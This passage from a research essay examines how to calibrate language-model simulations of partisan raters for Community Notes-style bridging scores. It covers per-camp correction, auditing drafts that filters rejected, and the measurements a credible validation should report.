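Choi and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Correction improved the estimate from their most biased prompt, moving the average rating of false claims from 1.77 to 2.12, against a true value of 2.04. But it made another prompt's nearly perfect estimate worse, moving it from 2.01 to 2.12. The corrected estimates for all four prompts were 2.11 or 2.12, which suggests that the simulations hardly affected the result.

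Wei and Zhu tested predictions of 83 outcomes from two large US surveys, using census data on more than three million people. Conventional models trained on past answers made estimates from the human sample as precise as those from a sample about 7% to 12% larger. With language models, the equivalent increase was less than 3%. The predictions used characteristics such as age, education and income but not party, so profiles that include party might do better on political texts.

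Language models compared better with conventional models when there were few past answers. On self-rated health, GPT-5-mini's predictions correlated at 0.44 with people's answers. A conventional model reached 0.33 after training on 100 people and 0.46 after training on 1,000. A language model may therefore be the better choice for a subject with few human ratings.

*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) reports a larger gain in one setting, where model predictions improved precision as much as adding nearly 50% more participants would. By the formula above, a gain of that size would require a correlation of almost 0.58. None of these studies used partisan ratings of notes, so the gain for such ratings is unknown.

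### Correcting each camp separately

A bridging score needs approval from both camps, so the operator should correct each camp's simulated ratings with ratings from its own members. Suppose a pool has 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning raters, and the simulation rates drafts 0.05 too high for the left and 0.20 too low for the right. Across the pool, the errors cancel (0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.20 = 0), so a pooled correction changes nothing, and the midpoint between the two camps' simulated ratings remains 0.075 too low.

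A pooled correction can also make a group's estimate worse. When Krsteski and colleagues applied one correction to everyone in the diet survey, the error fell for six of the seven groups they list but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. Good overall figures may also hide poor accuracy within a group. Tigre and Souto point out that in Argyle and colleagues' voting study, the correlation between simulated and real votes was at least 0.90 overall but only about 0.02 for political independents in 2020.

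Correcting each camp separately requires enough human ratings from the smaller camp. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.45, 100 human ratings split evenly between the camps give the midpoint a standard error of 0.045. Splitting them 80 to 20, like the pool, raises the standard error to 0.056, and it would take 156 ratings at that split to match the precision of the even split. More human ratings are also needed from the camp that the model simulates less accurately, because the simulated ratings add less information for that camp.

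### Why a single text's score stays wrong

Subtracting a simulation's average error from its ratings moves every draft's score by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. If the simulation overrates half of the drafts by 0.20 and underrates the other half by 0.20, its average error is zero, so the correction is zero and every score is still wrong by 0.20. Calibrating to party averages has the same limit.

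The correction therefore suits questions about many texts, such as whether right-leaning raters prefer drafts from a new version of an AI writer, but it cannot identify the best of 100 drafts.

An operator could instead adjust all raters' simulated ratings of each text, using the simulation's errors for the few people who had rated that text. But with ten human ratings and a correlation of 0.3 between simulated and human ratings, the simulation adds about as much information as one more human rating, and ten are already enough for a note to become Helpful.

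Applying an average correction from other texts would save ratings, but Emmenegger and colleagues show that it introduces bias whenever the errors differ. They instead use related tasks to learn a curve that converts model scores into human ones, then correct the result with 20 to 40 human labels from the task itself. This narrowed the uncertainty in their study of chatbot answers about the 2024 US election. For a single note, however, that would be more ratings than the operator was trying to avoid collecting. The researchers also found that with so few labels, tuning the weight on the same data made the estimates look more certain than they were.

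### Auditing rejected drafts

A random audit would reveal a filter's wrongful rejections by sending a small share of rejected drafts to human raters anyway.

Suppose a filter rejects 10,000 drafts and the operator submits a random 2% of them anyway. If 6 of these 200 drafts become Helpful, an estimated 3% of the rejected drafts, or about 300, were wrongly rejected. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval runs from about 140 to 640. If the drafts that passed produced 700 Helpful notes, the filter blocked roughly 300 of the 1,000 drafts that raters would have published.

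X's Community Writer held back every draft on 67,806 posts from the largest feed. Auditing one draft for 1% of these posts would take about 6,800 ratings, at ten per draft. If the true success rate were 2%, the audit would measure it to within about one percentage point. The filters' losses would exceed the program's successes if the rate were above 1.4%, and a one-point margin is too wide to show whether it is. Auditing 5% of the posts would narrow the margin to about half a point but would take about 34,000 ratings.

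Raters should evaluate the audited drafts like any others, without knowing which ones the filter rejected. The operator must also switch off early deletion for the audited drafts, or the audit would measure the deletion model's output instead of the raters' opinions. The operator would still withhold abusive drafts, so the results would not cover them.

An audit also provides training data that the filter has not selected. When the operator trains the next filter, each draft from a 2% audit should count 50 times, because it represents 50 rejected drafts. If the old filter was wrong about sarcasm, for example, the audited drafts would include sarcastic notes that people liked. Rare types of draft may need a higher sampling rate, which means each of those drafts should count fewer times.

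No operator appears to have published such an audit for Community Notes. X's quota discourages these audits because most audited drafts would probably fail and lower the writer's hit rate. X could fix this by excluding audited drafts from the hit rate.

### What a credible validation reports

A credible validation of simulated raters for bridging would include at least these five measurements, using texts and raters the model did not see in training.

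| Measurement | How to calculate it | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Error by camp | Average and typical difference between simulated and human ratings in each camp | Errors that cancel in the pool |
| Size of the gap | Simulated gap between the camps compared with the human gap, text by text | Exaggerated or missing disagreement |
| Agreement on which texts bridge | Share of bridging texts that the simulation finds, and share of its choices that people confirm | Errors that change decisions |
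| Test-retest reliability | Consistency of each simulated rater's repeated answers, compared with people's | Random answers that look like variety |
| Human floor | The same error measures between two samples of people | Targets that no simulation could reach |

Measuring agreement takes two figures because bridging texts are rare. If 10% of texts bridge, a simulation that labels every text as non-bridging agrees with people 90% of the time but finds none of the bridging texts.

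Bang and colleagues define the human floor as the error that a perfect simulation of the population would have. This floor can be high for notes. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.45, the average ratings from two groups of five people in the same camp will typically differ by 0.28.

The comparison is fair only if the simulation has as much sampling noise as the second human group. A very large simulated jury has almost none, so a perfect one would typically differ from the first human group by only 0.20. An error of 0.25 would be below the human floor, but the simulation could still improve.

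The test texts should include some that don't divide people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of language models with 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. A test limited to divisive notes would miss that kind of failure.

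Hullman and colleagues also argue that success on one set of cases can't rule out systematic bias on the next. An operator who validates a simulation on last year's notes would still need a new random sample of human ratings whenever the topics, raters or model change.
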